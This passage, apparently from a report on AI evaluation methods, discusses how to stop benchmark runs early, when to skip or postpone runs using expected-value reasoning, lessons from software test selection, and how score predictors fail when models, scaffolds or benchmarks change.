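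These savings depend heavily on the size of the planned test. Arviv and colleagues' full benchmark has 14,400 questions, so a run stopped after a fifth of them still covers almost 2,900. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. If an agent solves 60% of them, and the tasks count as a sample of similar problems, even the full benchmark gives a 95% interval of about ±4.3 points, so the 2.5-point rule would never stop the run. On a benchmark of this size, the rules for clear differences and required levels are more useful.

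Optstop saves mostly by cutting repeat attempts at the same questions. In each of nine settings, its developer ran about 200 questions ten times each and noted where optstop would have stopped. Three of the settings had pass-or-fail scoring, as most agent benchmarks do. In these, optstop would have stopped after about 320, 460 and 815 attempts, so a team that asks each question only once, about 200 attempts in all, would have saved nothing. The largest savings, 93% to 97%, came from writing tasks with continuous scores, because such scores carry more information than a pass or fail.

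Across the nine settings, the score after stopping early differed from the full score by only 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. However, none of the settings involved an agent, and the uncertainty intervals may be too narrow. In simulations of pass-or-fail tests, 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

Stopping early is particularly risky when successes are rare, because a long run of failures makes the estimate look very precise. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with *δ*, which delays the stop. The nine settings did not test this safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. The developer of optstop tested it separately with artificial data.

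A team could combine optstop with EarlyEval, but the credible interval would then be calculated as if predicted outcomes had been measured. On TerminalBench, the failure classifier alone lowered the scores of unseen models by two points on average. More attempts would narrow the interval but not remove this error.

### When failure means running out of budget

Most agent evaluations already stop some attempts early by limiting how many tokens an agent can use. If the agent reaches the limit, the evaluation records a failure, even though the agent might have succeeded with more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks were not solved until the budget reached at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. One long exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, needed at least 30 million.

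Token limits affect newer models more. AISI estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with 80% success. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The trend across the best models of the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so a low limit also makes progress look slower than it is.

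The effect varies between benchmarks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used budgets well above the usual ones to test six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Extended budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
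| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small mainly because their usual budgets are already large. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems, so the gain amounts to between one and two extra solutions per model. The agents could submit many answers, and any correct one counted. In half of the attempts they learned whether each answer was right, which raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 to 15.5 points. An agent that can submit only one answer would probably gain less.

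These findings suggest that failure classifiers trained on older agents may misjudge newer ones. Twenty steps without progress may have reliably predicted failure in an older model, but a newer one might still recover. Some of the old failures may also be attempts that hit a limit, so the classifier would learn to treat long attempts as failures. It would then stop the new model's long attempts and record them as failures, including some that would have succeeded. The resulting score would be too low on exactly the tasks where the new model has improved.

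EarlyEval's results contain some evidence of this. The top three agents on TerminalBench all used Claude Opus 4.5. When Shi and colleagues removed that model from the training data, the classifiers had to predict these agents' outcomes from weaker agents' attempts. The failure classifier lowered the three agents' scores by 3.6, 1.2 and 4.6 points, an average of 3.1, compared with 2.0 across all agents. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since an agent that solves more tasks has more successes to lose. But a team measuring how much better its new model is will underestimate the improvement.

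The effect could be larger in practice, because a team that evaluates a new model can train classifiers only on data from older agents. Shi and colleagues did not separate older agents from newer ones. When they tested the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the training data included GPT-5.2, released three months later.

One possible precaution is to stop an attempt for predicted failure only after it has used as many tokens as successful attempts at similar tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. The minimum would therefore have to be much higher for long tasks, which would reduce the savings because the longest failures are also the most expensive. The right minimum may also change as models become more efficient.

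Statistical stopping doesn't have this problem, because every attempt it counts can use its full budget. It can also free up tokens for larger budgets, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents optstop partly as a response to the rising cost of such budgets. If a team has planned ten attempts per task and the estimate is precise enough after four, the team could give each attempt two and a half times as many tokens for the same total.

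## Turning a prediction into a decision to run, postpone or skip

A team that expects a model to score 41 on a benchmark still has to decide whether to pay for the run. The decision depends on how much the run costs, what the team would do differently after a surprising result, and how much harm missing that result would cause. Software companies have studied the same decision for more than a decade because they run huge numbers of automated tests on their code and most of the tests pass.

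### How software companies skip tests

In continuous integration, developers merge their changes into a shared codebase many times a day, and automated tests check each change. *SoK* (Kazemi Arani, Zahedi and colleagues, 2023) identifies 44 studies that apply machine learning to this process, 25 of them on retesting software after a change.

Google runs the tests that a code change could affect before the developer can commit the change, then runs them again after the commit. *Efficacy Presubmit* (Spragins, 2018) describes a classifier that predicts which tests will fail in the first round, using features such as each test's recent failures, its running time and how closely it relates to the edited files. The team set the threshold so that the classifier would skip very few failing tests, and it skips about 25% of the passing ones. Skipping a failing test does limited damage because the test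 still runs in the second round. If it fails then, Google reverses the change and the developers lose some time.

Facebook's *Predictive test selection* describes a similar system, which learns from past code changes and their test results. It halved testing infrastructure costs while still reporting over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher probably because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to expose it. If the system had a 95% chance of running each failing test, independently of the others, it would miss a change that broke three tests about once in 8,000 cases. AI evaluations have less of this redundancy, since a team may have only one benchmark for a given ability.

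At Microsoft, Herzig, Greiler and colleagues (2015), in *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality*, compared the expected costs of running and skipping each test:

cost of running = machine time + *P*(false alarm) × cost of an inspection

cost of skipping = *P*(defect) × cost per engineer-hour × hours of delay × engineers affected

The first probability is the share of the test's past runs under the same conditions that raised a false alarm, and the second is the share that found a real defect. A minute of machine time cost $0.03, an inspection $9.60, and an hour of delay $4.20 per engineer.

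A ten-minute test that raised four false alarms and found seven defects in 100 runs costs an average of $0.68 to run, at $0.03 a minute and $9.60 per false alarm (10 × $0.03 + 0.04 × $9.60). Skipping it costs an average of $0.29 (0.07 × $4.20) for each engineer-hour of delay that a missed defect would cause, so the test is worth running if a missed defect would hold up three engineers for an hour. If the test had found only one defect in 1,000 runs, with the same false-alarm rate, a missed defect would have to cause about 160 engineer-hours of delay to justify running it.

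The rule takes effect after 50 recorded runs, and it skips a test only if the same test will check the same change later. That later check is essential because the rule gives a test that has never found a defect a defect probability of zero, and so always skips it. A test that finds a defect in one run out of 20 still has an 8% chance of finding none in its first 50 runs.

Herzig and colleagues simulated the rule on more than 37 million recorded test executions from three products. It would have saved about $1.6 million for Windows, $2.0 million for the business software Dynamics and $0.1 million for Office, after subtracting the cost of defects found late. In Dynamics, nearly all of the saving came from engineers not having to investigate false alarms, and only $20,000 came from machine time. For AI evaluations too, the cost of a run should include the hours people spend reading transcripts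 and checking odd results.

*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) reports larger savings at the company T-Technologies. The system selected 15% of the tests, found over 95% of the failures and made test execution 5.9 times faster. However, the paper also reports that the deployed system runs at most 50 tests per change, or 0.8% of the total, and that selecting this share found only 60% of the failures in a test on past data. It is therefore unclear which setting the 15%, 95% and 5.9 figures describe.

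| System | Evidence | Saving | Missed at first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | In use | About 25% of passing tests | Very few failures, no figure given |
| Facebook | In use | Half of infrastructure cost | Under 5% of test failures, under 0.1% of faulty changes |
| Microsoft Windows | Simulation | 40.6% of test runs | 0.2% of defects |
| Microsoft Office | Simulation | 34.9% of test runs | 8.7% of defects |
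| Microsoft Dynamics | Simulation | 50.4% of test runs | 13.4% of defects |
| T-Technologies | In use | 85% of tests | Under 5% of test failures |

These figures come from different companies with different tests, so they are a poor guide to which method is best. *What helped, and what did not?* (Jin and Servant, 2021) compares ten techniques more fairly by applying them to the records of 100 open-source projects. Among the techniques that skip tests, those that saved more time almost always missed more failures. Even techniques that skipped only changes that seemed harmless, such as edits to documentation, missed a fairly high share of failures.

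One technique in the comparison predicted each result mainly from the previous one. After a pass, it skipped the next run and so got no new result, which led it to keep skipping and miss most failures. Any rule that learns only from the runs it allows can keep skipping for the same reason.

### What does not carry over

AI evaluators have far fewer past cases than software teams. Herzig and colleagues had 37 million test executions, whereas the BenchPress matrix contains 2,604 scores. Even software teams can lack useful records. In *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026) studied three large projects and found that 39% of the failing tests had no earlier failure on record. They instead trained a predictor on which tests developers had edited together with which code. Every project keeps that history, and the predictor was nearly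 as good as one trained on failures. It is hard to think of an equally plentiful substitute for AI evaluation results.

A software test that the predictor skips usually runs later, so a wrong prediction only delays the discovery of a failure. In this report's terms, the companies are mostly postponing tests rather than skipping them. An AI team that skips a benchmark may have no later stage that includes it, so a wrong prediction could go undetected until users notice a problem.

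Before a team can apply a skipping rule, it has to state which scores would lead to which actions, such as adopting a new model if it reaches 50%. A failed software test means that somebody has to fix the code, but a benchmark score of 47% does not call for any particular action. If no score would change the team's decision, it can skip the run however uncertain the prediction is, unless it wants the result for another purpose, such as training the predictor.

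### The basic rule

Let *C* be the cost of a run, *p* the probability that its result would change the team's decision, and *L* the loss if the team makes the wrong decision because it skipped the run. A team that runs the evaluation pays *C* and then decides correctly. A team that skips it pays nothing at first, but loses *L* with probability *p*. Skipping is therefore cheaper on average when

*p* × *L* < *C*

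Suppose a company will switch its programming assistant to a new model if the model scores at least 50 on a benchmark that costs $700 to run. The predicted score is 41, and the predictor's median absolute error is 4.6 points, about the same as BenchPress's. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, half of them are within 0.674 standard deviations of zero, so the standard deviation is 4.6/0.674, or about 6.8 points. The threshold is 9 points, or 1.32 standard deviations, above the prediction, so the probability *p* that the model reaches it is about 0.09.

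The company should skip the run if *L* is less than about $7,500, which is $700 divided by this probability. It does not need an exact figure for *L*, only a judgment of whether missing a good model would cost more or less than $7,500. If the better assistant would save each of 100 programmers ten minutes a week, at $60 an hour, missing it would cost $1,000 a week, and the total would pass $7,500 within two months.

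The normal distribution may underestimate how often large errors occur. If BenchPress's errors were normal, a median error of 4.6 points would give 90% intervals about 22 points wide, but its intervals are about 27 points wide. Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose heavier tails make large errors more likely, would give 28 points for the same median. The table compares the two distributions for the prediction of 41 and a prediction of 25.

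| Distribution of errors | Predicted 41: chance of reaching 50 | Skip if a miss costs less than | Predicted 25: chance of reaching 50 | Skip if a miss costs less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 9.3% | $7,500 | 0.012% | $5.7 million |
| Student's *t* | 11.6% | $6,000 | 1.3% | $55,000 |

The choice of distribution makes little difference for the prediction of 41, but it changes the probability a hundredfold for the prediction of 25, even though both distributions have the same median error. A team would need many thousands of past cases to check a probability of 0.012%, so it should not skip a run with millions of dollars at stake just because a normal curve gives a probability that small.

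A systematic error matters more when the prediction is near the threshold. If the predictor underestimates new models by five points on average, a model predicted to score 41 has an expected score of 46. Assuming normally distributed errors, its chance of reaching 50 rises to 28%. A $700 run is then worthwhile if a miss costs more than $2,500.

The rule also assigns the same loss to every miss, but failing to adopt a model that would have scored 51 loses the company less than missing one that would have scored 65. If the loss grows with each point above 50, the company can replace *p* × *L* with the expected number of points above 50 times the value of a point. If prediction errors are normally distributed, a model that reaches 50 exceeds it by 3.2 points on average. Multiplying this by the 9.3% chance of reaching 50 gives 0.30 expected points, so the $700 run is worthwhile if each point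 is worth more than about $2,350.

Real runs are noisy. If a single run would correct a wrong prediction only 80% of the time, its value falls to 0.8 × *p* × *L*, and the loss needed to justify spending the $700 rises from $7,500 to about $9,400. This calculation still ignores cases where a noisy result would turn a right decision into a wrong one.

### When waiting is cheaper

Postponing a run can be cheaper than running it immediately or skipping it, because the team may later find that it doesn't need the result. Suppose the new model also has to pass a security review next week, which 60% of candidates fail. Missing a model that deserves adoption would cost $20,000, and adopting it a week late would cost $2,000. The chance that the model passes the review and reaches 50 on the benchmark is 0.4 × 9.3%, or 3.7%, if the two are independent.

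| Choice | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Run now | $700 |
| Skip | 3.7% × $20,000 = about $750 |
| Wait for the review, then run if the model passes | 40% × $700 + 3.7% × $2,000 = about $355 |

Waiting costs half as much as running the benchmark now, mostly because the company usually avoids the run altogether. Waiting is no longer cheaper if the delay is expensive. For example, if adopting a good model a week late cost $12,000, waiting would cost about $730, and the company should run the benchmark now.

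### Which runs to do first

A team with a limited budget also needs to know which runs to do first. The product *p* × *L* is the *expected value of information*, the average amount by which knowing the result would improve the team's decision. The team can divide this by the cost of each run and rank the runs by value per dollar. The figures below are invented, but the costs are within the ranges for real agent benchmarks.

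| Benchmark | Cost | Chance of changing a decision | Loss from a miss | Expected value | Value per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service | $50 | 2% | $15,000 | $300 | 6.0 |
| Programming | $700 | 9% | $20,000 | $1,800 | 2.6 |
| Web research | $1,300 | 30% | $5,000 | $1,500 | 1.2 |

All three runs are worth more than they cost, so a team with enough money should do them all. With a budget of $1,400, it should run the customer-service and programming benchmarks, which together cost $750 and have an expected value of $2,100. A team that started with the benchmark whose result is most uncertain would run web research and then have only enough money left for customer service. It would spend $1,350 for an expected value of $1,800.

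The ranking can change after each run because benchmark scores are correlated. If the model does much better than expected at programming, its predicted web-research score should rise too, and so should the estimated probability that it crosses that benchmark's threshold. The team should therefore update its predictions before choosing the next run.

This correlation also makes a probe benchmark valuable even when no decision depends on the probe's own score. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of doing well on a cheap coding quiz. A good result would raise its chance of reaching 50 on the programming benchmark from 9% to 30%, and a bad result would lower it to 2%. Without the quiz, the company would run the programming benchmark, because the $700 cost is less than the expected loss from skipping it (9% × $20,000, or $1,800). With the quiz, it runs the benchmark only after a good result, at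 an average cost of $175. After a bad result, it skips the benchmark and accepts an expected loss of 2% × $20,000, or $400, which adds $300 on average. The average total is $475 instead of $700, so the quiz is worth using if it costs less than $225.

### Letting the predictor abstain

A predictor can *abstain* when it is too uncertain, as EarlyEval does, and the team then runs the evaluation.

A *risk-coverage curve* shows what a team gains from abstention. To draw one, the team sorts past cases from the most to the least trustworthy prediction and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. For skip decisions, the useful error rate is the share of false skips. In the following invented example, a team has 1,000 past cases, each run costs $700 and each false skip costs $20,000.

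| Coverage | False skips | Cost of the remaining runs | Loss from false skips | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | $700,000 | $0 | $700,000 |
| 20% | 1 | $560,000 | $20,000 | $580,000 |
| 50% | 5 | $350,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 |
| 80% | 24 | $140,000 | $480,000 | $620,000 |
| 100% | 60 | $0 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |

Of these options, 50% coverage is the cheapest. Under the basic rule, a skip pays off if its chance of being false is below $700/$20,000, or 3.5%. Raising coverage from 50% to 80% adds 300 skips, of which 19 (6.3%) are false, so on average the added skips cost more than they save. The overall error rate at 80% coverage is still only 3% (24 of 800), because it includes the easy cases the team already skips. The team should therefore look at the error rate of the skips it is about to add.

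The order of the cases should depend on the chance of crossing the threshold, which can be high even when the expected error is small. If the threshold is 50, a predicted score of 15 with a median error of ten points has about a 1% chance of reaching it, assuming normal errors. A predicted score of 48 with a median error of two points has a 25% chance. BenchPress's reliability ranking would rank the second prediction as more reliable, because it estimates the size of the error without considering a threshold.

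### Conformal intervals and the cases that are skipped

*Conformal prediction* calculates intervals without assuming that errors follow any particular distribution. The team predicts the scores of past cases that it did not use to train the predictor, then sorts the absolute errors from smallest to largest. With 99 such cases, the 90th smallest error gives the 90% interval. If that error is 13 points, the interval for a new case extends 13 points above and below its predicted score. BenchPress's intervals use a version of this method.

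The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 past cases, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The new error therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error. A 99% interval needs at least 99 past cases, and a 99.9% interval needs at least 999.

A cautious team might skip a run only when the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. For the predicted score of 41, the team would run the benchmark because the interval of 28 to 54 includes the threshold of 50. Under the basic rule, the team would skip the same run if a miss cost less than $7,500. The interval rule is simpler because it doesn't require an estimate of the loss, but without that estimate the team could spend $700 to avoid a trivial mistake.

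A skipping rule based on 90% prediction intervals can also fail to prevent serious mistakes, because the 90% guarantee is an average over all cases and the team skips only some of them. Out of 1,000 intervals, about 100 will miss the true score. If the team skips 200 runs, all 100 misses could be among them without violating the guarantee, and half of the intervals the team relied on would be wrong.

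A less extreme version could easily happen. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 cases are ordinary models, and the intervals contain their true scores 97% of the time. The other 200 are programming specialists with weak general skills, whose intervals contain the true score only 62% of the time. Average coverage is still 90%. Because the specialists score low on other tests, the predictor gives them low programming scores, so their runs are more likely to be skipped. If the team skips 120 ordinary models and 80 specialists, about 34 of those 200 intervals will be wrong, or 17%. Most of the errors will involve specialists that are better than predicted, which are the models the company would have wanted to find.

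The team can reduce this problem by calculating intervals separately for specialist models, or only from past cases similar to those it would skip. Each interval is then based on fewer past cases, and the team has to know in advance which groups matter. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every kind of model without further assumptions about the errors.

Measuring false skips directly may be simpler. The team fixes a rule, such as skipping every run with a predicted score below 35, and then counts how many past models with such predictions reached 50. If two out of 80 did, the estimated false-skip rate is 2.5%, below the 3.5% limit in the earlier example. But with only 80 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 9%, so the team could not be sure that the rule saves money.

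## What happens when models, scaffolds or benchmarks change

A predictor's error rate on past cases is a good guide to its accuracy on the next case only if the next case resembles them. It may not if it involves a model stronger than any on record, a new training method or model family, a new scaffold, or a new or revised benchmark. Some of these changes affect only the predictor's inputs, while others change how the inputs relate to the evaluation result.

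### Changed inputs and changed relations

Suppose a team uses a cheap coding quiz to predict scores on an agent benchmark. Past models scored between 20 and 60 on the quiz, and usually about ten points lower on the benchmark. If a new model scores 90 on the quiz, the ten-point rule predicts 80 on the benchmark. The rule may still hold, or benchmark scores may level off at 70 because the remaining tasks are much harder. The team can't tell which from past models, because none scored above 60 on the quiz. Statisticians call a change in only the inputs *covariate shift*.

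Suppose the team switches to a better scaffold, and a model with a quiz score of 50 now solves 60% of the agent tasks instead of 40%. The quiz needs no scaffold, so the model's score is still 50, an ordinary input for the predictor. The predictor therefore still outputs 40%, with its usual narrow interval. This change in the relation between input and result is called *concept shift*.

A team can detect a changed input before running the benchmark by checking whether the new model's features lie within the range of the predictor's training data. If the relation between features and scores changes, the features still look normal, so the team can detect this only from new results on the target benchmark.

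A stronger model mostly changes the predictor's inputs, while a new scaffold changes how those inputs relate to benchmark scores. A new training method can change both. Revising a benchmark changes the relation for every model at once, and a new benchmark has no results to train a predictor on.

### Models stronger than those on record

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tests how well predictors that learn from weak models' results estimate the scores of strong models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt collected item-level results for at least 84 models on each of 19 benchmarks, including the image-recognition test ImageNet. Each method could use the complete results of some models, but had to estimate the full score of each other model from its results on only 50 items.

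Every method was tested on similar models and on stronger ones. For similar models, each method learned from a random 75% of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. For stronger models, it learned from the weakest half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The errors are average absolute differences between the predicted and full scores, in points.

| Method | How it estimates the full score | Similar models | Stronger models |
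| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | Averages the results on 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with regression | Learns from earlier models how the 50 results relate to the full score | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 samples with regression | Repeats this and keeps the most accurate sample | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Lasso | Uses a regression that picks its own items | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Double optimisation | Adjusts the choice of items and the regression together | 3.0 | 8.2 |
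| Principal components | Fills in the other items from a few factors | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Weighted anchor points | Runs one item per cluster of similar items and weights it by the cluster's size | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor points with regression | Runs one item per cluster, then fits a regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Item response theory (IRT) | Runs one item per cluster, then fits an IRT model | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| IRT with anchor points | Combines the IRT estimate with the weighted one | 3.3 | 4.7 |
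| Corrected random sample | Adjusts the sample's average for how easy the sample was | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Among similar models, a regression on random items cut the error by more than a third, and searching through 10,000 samples for better items added little. With stronger models, the same regression had about three times the error of the plain average. Measuring more items hardly reduced that error, which was still 11.1 points with 200 items, compared with 2.0 for the average.

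A regression can underestimate a new model that solves items every earlier model failed. In an extreme case, suppose every earlier model failed 20 of the 50 items in the sample. Results on those items never varied, so the regression gives them no weight. If a new model solves the other 30 items and 15 of these 20, it scores 90% on the sample, but the regression estimates about 60%, the score of an earlier model that solved only the same 30.

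The test is harder than most real decisions because it leaves out the 20% of models ranked just below the strong ones. A team would normally have results for last month's best models, which may be one reason BenchPress's errors on new releases were much smaller.

Strength isn't the only thing that matters. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also measured how similar two models' results were, as

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

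Two models that each score 80% would agree on 68% of items by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. For almost every method except the plain average, errors tended to be larger for models less similar to the earlier ones.

The corrected random sample, which the paper proposes, is a version of *augmented inverse propensity weighting*. For each new model, a regression learns from the 50 measured items how the model's results relate to earlier models' results on the same items. It then predicts every item, and the estimate is

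estimate = sample average + (1 − *n*/*N*) × (average prediction for unmeasured items − average prediction for measured items)

where *n* is the number of measured items and *N* the number in the benchmark. Suppose a model passes 30 of 50 items from a benchmark of 1,000. The predictions average 60% on the measured items and 56% on the others, which suggests that the sample was a little easy. The estimate is 60 + 0.95 × (56 − 60), or 56.2%. If earlier models are no guide to the new one, the regression predicts about the same result for every item, the two averages cancel, and the sample average remains.

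This resembles the correction that Angelopoulos and colleagues use, but the regression is fitted to the same 50 results used to correct it. This can leave a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. The method beat the plain average for stronger models on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, by an average of 12.6% with 50 items but only 2.3% with 200.

The paper concludes that doubling the random sample beats every method, even among similar models. Its averages support this only for stronger models, where 100 random items gave an error of 3.1 points and the corrected sample of 50 gave 4.0. Among similar models, the best method reached 2.7 points with 50 items, while 100 random items gave 3.3. For a new frontier model, running another 50 items would therefore probably help more than using a predictor.

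### New training methods

ARC-AGI-1, the set of abstract puzzles that BenchPress selected as a probe, shows how a training method can change the relation between benchmarks. From 2019 to 2024, developers improved their models on most tests by training larger models on more data, but this did little to raise ARC-AGI-1 scores, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Scores rose only when OpenAI introduced models such as o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that by May 2025, o3 at a medium setting solved 53% of the puzzles. A predictor trained on the older models would have learned that ARC-AGI-1 scores barely rise even when other scores rise a lot, and would have predicted the same for o3. A feature that marks reasoning models would help, but only once the predictor's training data includes several of them.

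Training can also raise a probe score without improving the ability that the score used to indicate. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's exact mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt neither gave that mapping nor mentioned ARC. The organisation takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. If a developer trains a model on many similar puzzles, the model's ARC-AGI-1 score goes up, and a predictor that uses ARC-AGI-1 as a probe will overestimate the model's scores on other benchmarks.

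### New scaffolds and partial runs

Ndzomga tested how well an agent's results on part of a benchmark predict its full result, using eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. One benchmark, TerminalBench, had 101 agents in 23 scaffolds. The other seven came from HAL, and each had 13 to 38 agents and two scaffolds.

The table shows results for the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, averaged across benchmarks. *R*² compares the errors in the predicted scores with the spread of the true scores. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score.

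| Agents to predict | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | *R*² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, trained on the same scaffold | 0.96 | 93.5% | 0.89 |
| One agent, trained on all others | 0.95 | 92.5% | 0.90 |
| Agents submitted later | 0.90 | 90.5% | 0.71 |
| Agents in a new scaffold | 0.92 | 90% | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 92% | 0.54 |

Predictions can rank agents correctly even when the predicted scores are far off. For example, if three agents have true scores of 40, 50 and 60 and predicted scores of 60, 70 and 80, the order is perfect, but *R*² is 1 − 1,200/200, or −5. A new scaffold could cause this kind of error if it helped every agent more on the selected tasks than on the rest, and so made all the predictions too high by a similar amount.

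The table is weaker evidence about scaffolds than it appears. *R*² is lowest for a random fifth of the agents, where nothing has changed systematically. On a HAL benchmark, that fifth is about three to eight agents, and if their true scores are close, even small errors produce a low *R*². The results are also inflated because the best method for each benchmark was picked in hindsight. Averaged over all methods, the rank correlation for a new scaffold is 0.87 and *R*² is 0.50. The gap between the two measures is clearest on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, where *R*² for new scaffolds fell below zero while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

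### Running only tasks of medium difficulty

Ndzomga's rule aims to preserve the order of agents while running only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. Agents are ranked by their average result on those tasks. Tasks outside this range contribute less to a ranking because they separate fewer pairs of agents. For example, 30 agents form 435 pairs, and a task that 15 of them solve separates 225 of those pairs, while a task that only one solves separates 29.

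The filter's average rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.93 for new scaffolds and 0.95 for agents submitted later. On TerminalBench it did no better than the same number of random tasks; both reached 0.98. It helped more on CORE-Bench Hard, where it kept only about 14 tasks and reached 0.90, against an average of 0.78 for random selections. Choosing the hardest tasks was by far the worst approach Ndzomga tried, so the main benefit seems to come from leaving out tasks that nearly every agent fails. Using the filter to rank agents on a small benchmark is an exception to the advice to use a random subset, but a team that needs an unbiased score should still sample at random.

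The filter needs full results from five to ten agents to start, and from about 15 before the selection is stable. It also needs enough tasks in the middle range. SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four such tasks out of 65, and its rank correlation was 0.74.

A large jump in ability causes a different problem, because the filter has removed the tasks that only a much stronger agent could solve. Suppose a benchmark has 30 easy tasks, 40 medium ones and 30 hard ones. Two new agents solve all the easy tasks and 39 of the medium ones, but one solves three hard tasks and the other solves 20. With the hard tasks removed, the two agents tie, although their full scores differ by 17 points. Ndzomga recommends a full run after such a jump.

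### Moving a model to another scaffold

In Ndzomga's tests, every agent ran the selected tasks in its own scaffold, so the partial results already included the scaffold's effect. It is much harder to predict which model will do best in a scaffold from results in a different one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, by Hardy, Azam and colleagues, examines this with 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds on HAL's nine benchmarks. It divides the variation in results into parts associated with models, tasks, scaffolds and their combinations, then calculates an *inter-scaffold reliability*:

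reliability = (*M* + *T*/*n*) / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *S* + *E*/*n*)

*M* is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds and tasks. *T* is the variance from models being better at some tasks than others, *S* is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and *E* is the remaining variance. As the number of tasks (*n*) grows, the reliability approaches *M*/(*M* + *S*). If a model's fit with the scaffold matters as much as its lasting ability (*S* = *M*), adding tasks can't raise the reliability above 0.5.

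The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. If scores in two scaffolds follow a joint normal distribution, two models rank in the same order in both scaffolds about 55% of the time at the lower estimate and 82% at the higher one. The estimates are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, with 95% intervals of 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard.

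Both studies use Online Mind2Web, and their results are compatible. Agents in a new scaffold ranked almost the same on the roughly 95 tasks selected by the medium-difficulty filter as on the full set of 300 (correlation 0.91). A team can therefore test a new agent on fewer tasks, but it can't use an old ranking of models in one scaffold to decide which model to put in another.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of Online Mind2Web's model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, and that none of the nine benchmarks would gain more than 0.10. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine helps more, raising the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. However, the combined ranking is of general agent ability, so it may not identify the best model for a particular job.

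Changing the scaffold also changed which tasks a model solved, sometimes with little effect on its average score. This is a problem for tools that predict results on individual tasks, such as EarlyEval, whose success classifier was often wrong on an unfamiliar scaffold.

### A benchmark that began near zero

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. At each turn, the model receives a grid of coloured cells and chooses an action, and it has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them completed at their first attempt. For each level that a model completes,

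level score = (actions a person needs / actions the model needs)²

with a cap slightly above human efficiency. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes ten therefore gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, completing only the first one as efficiently as a person earns 6.7%.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok-4.20 scored 0.10%, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. These scores are from 55 games that developers can't inspect. A model would score 0.50% if it completed the first level of four games and nothing else. The next two models scored lower than Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

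Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by late July (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

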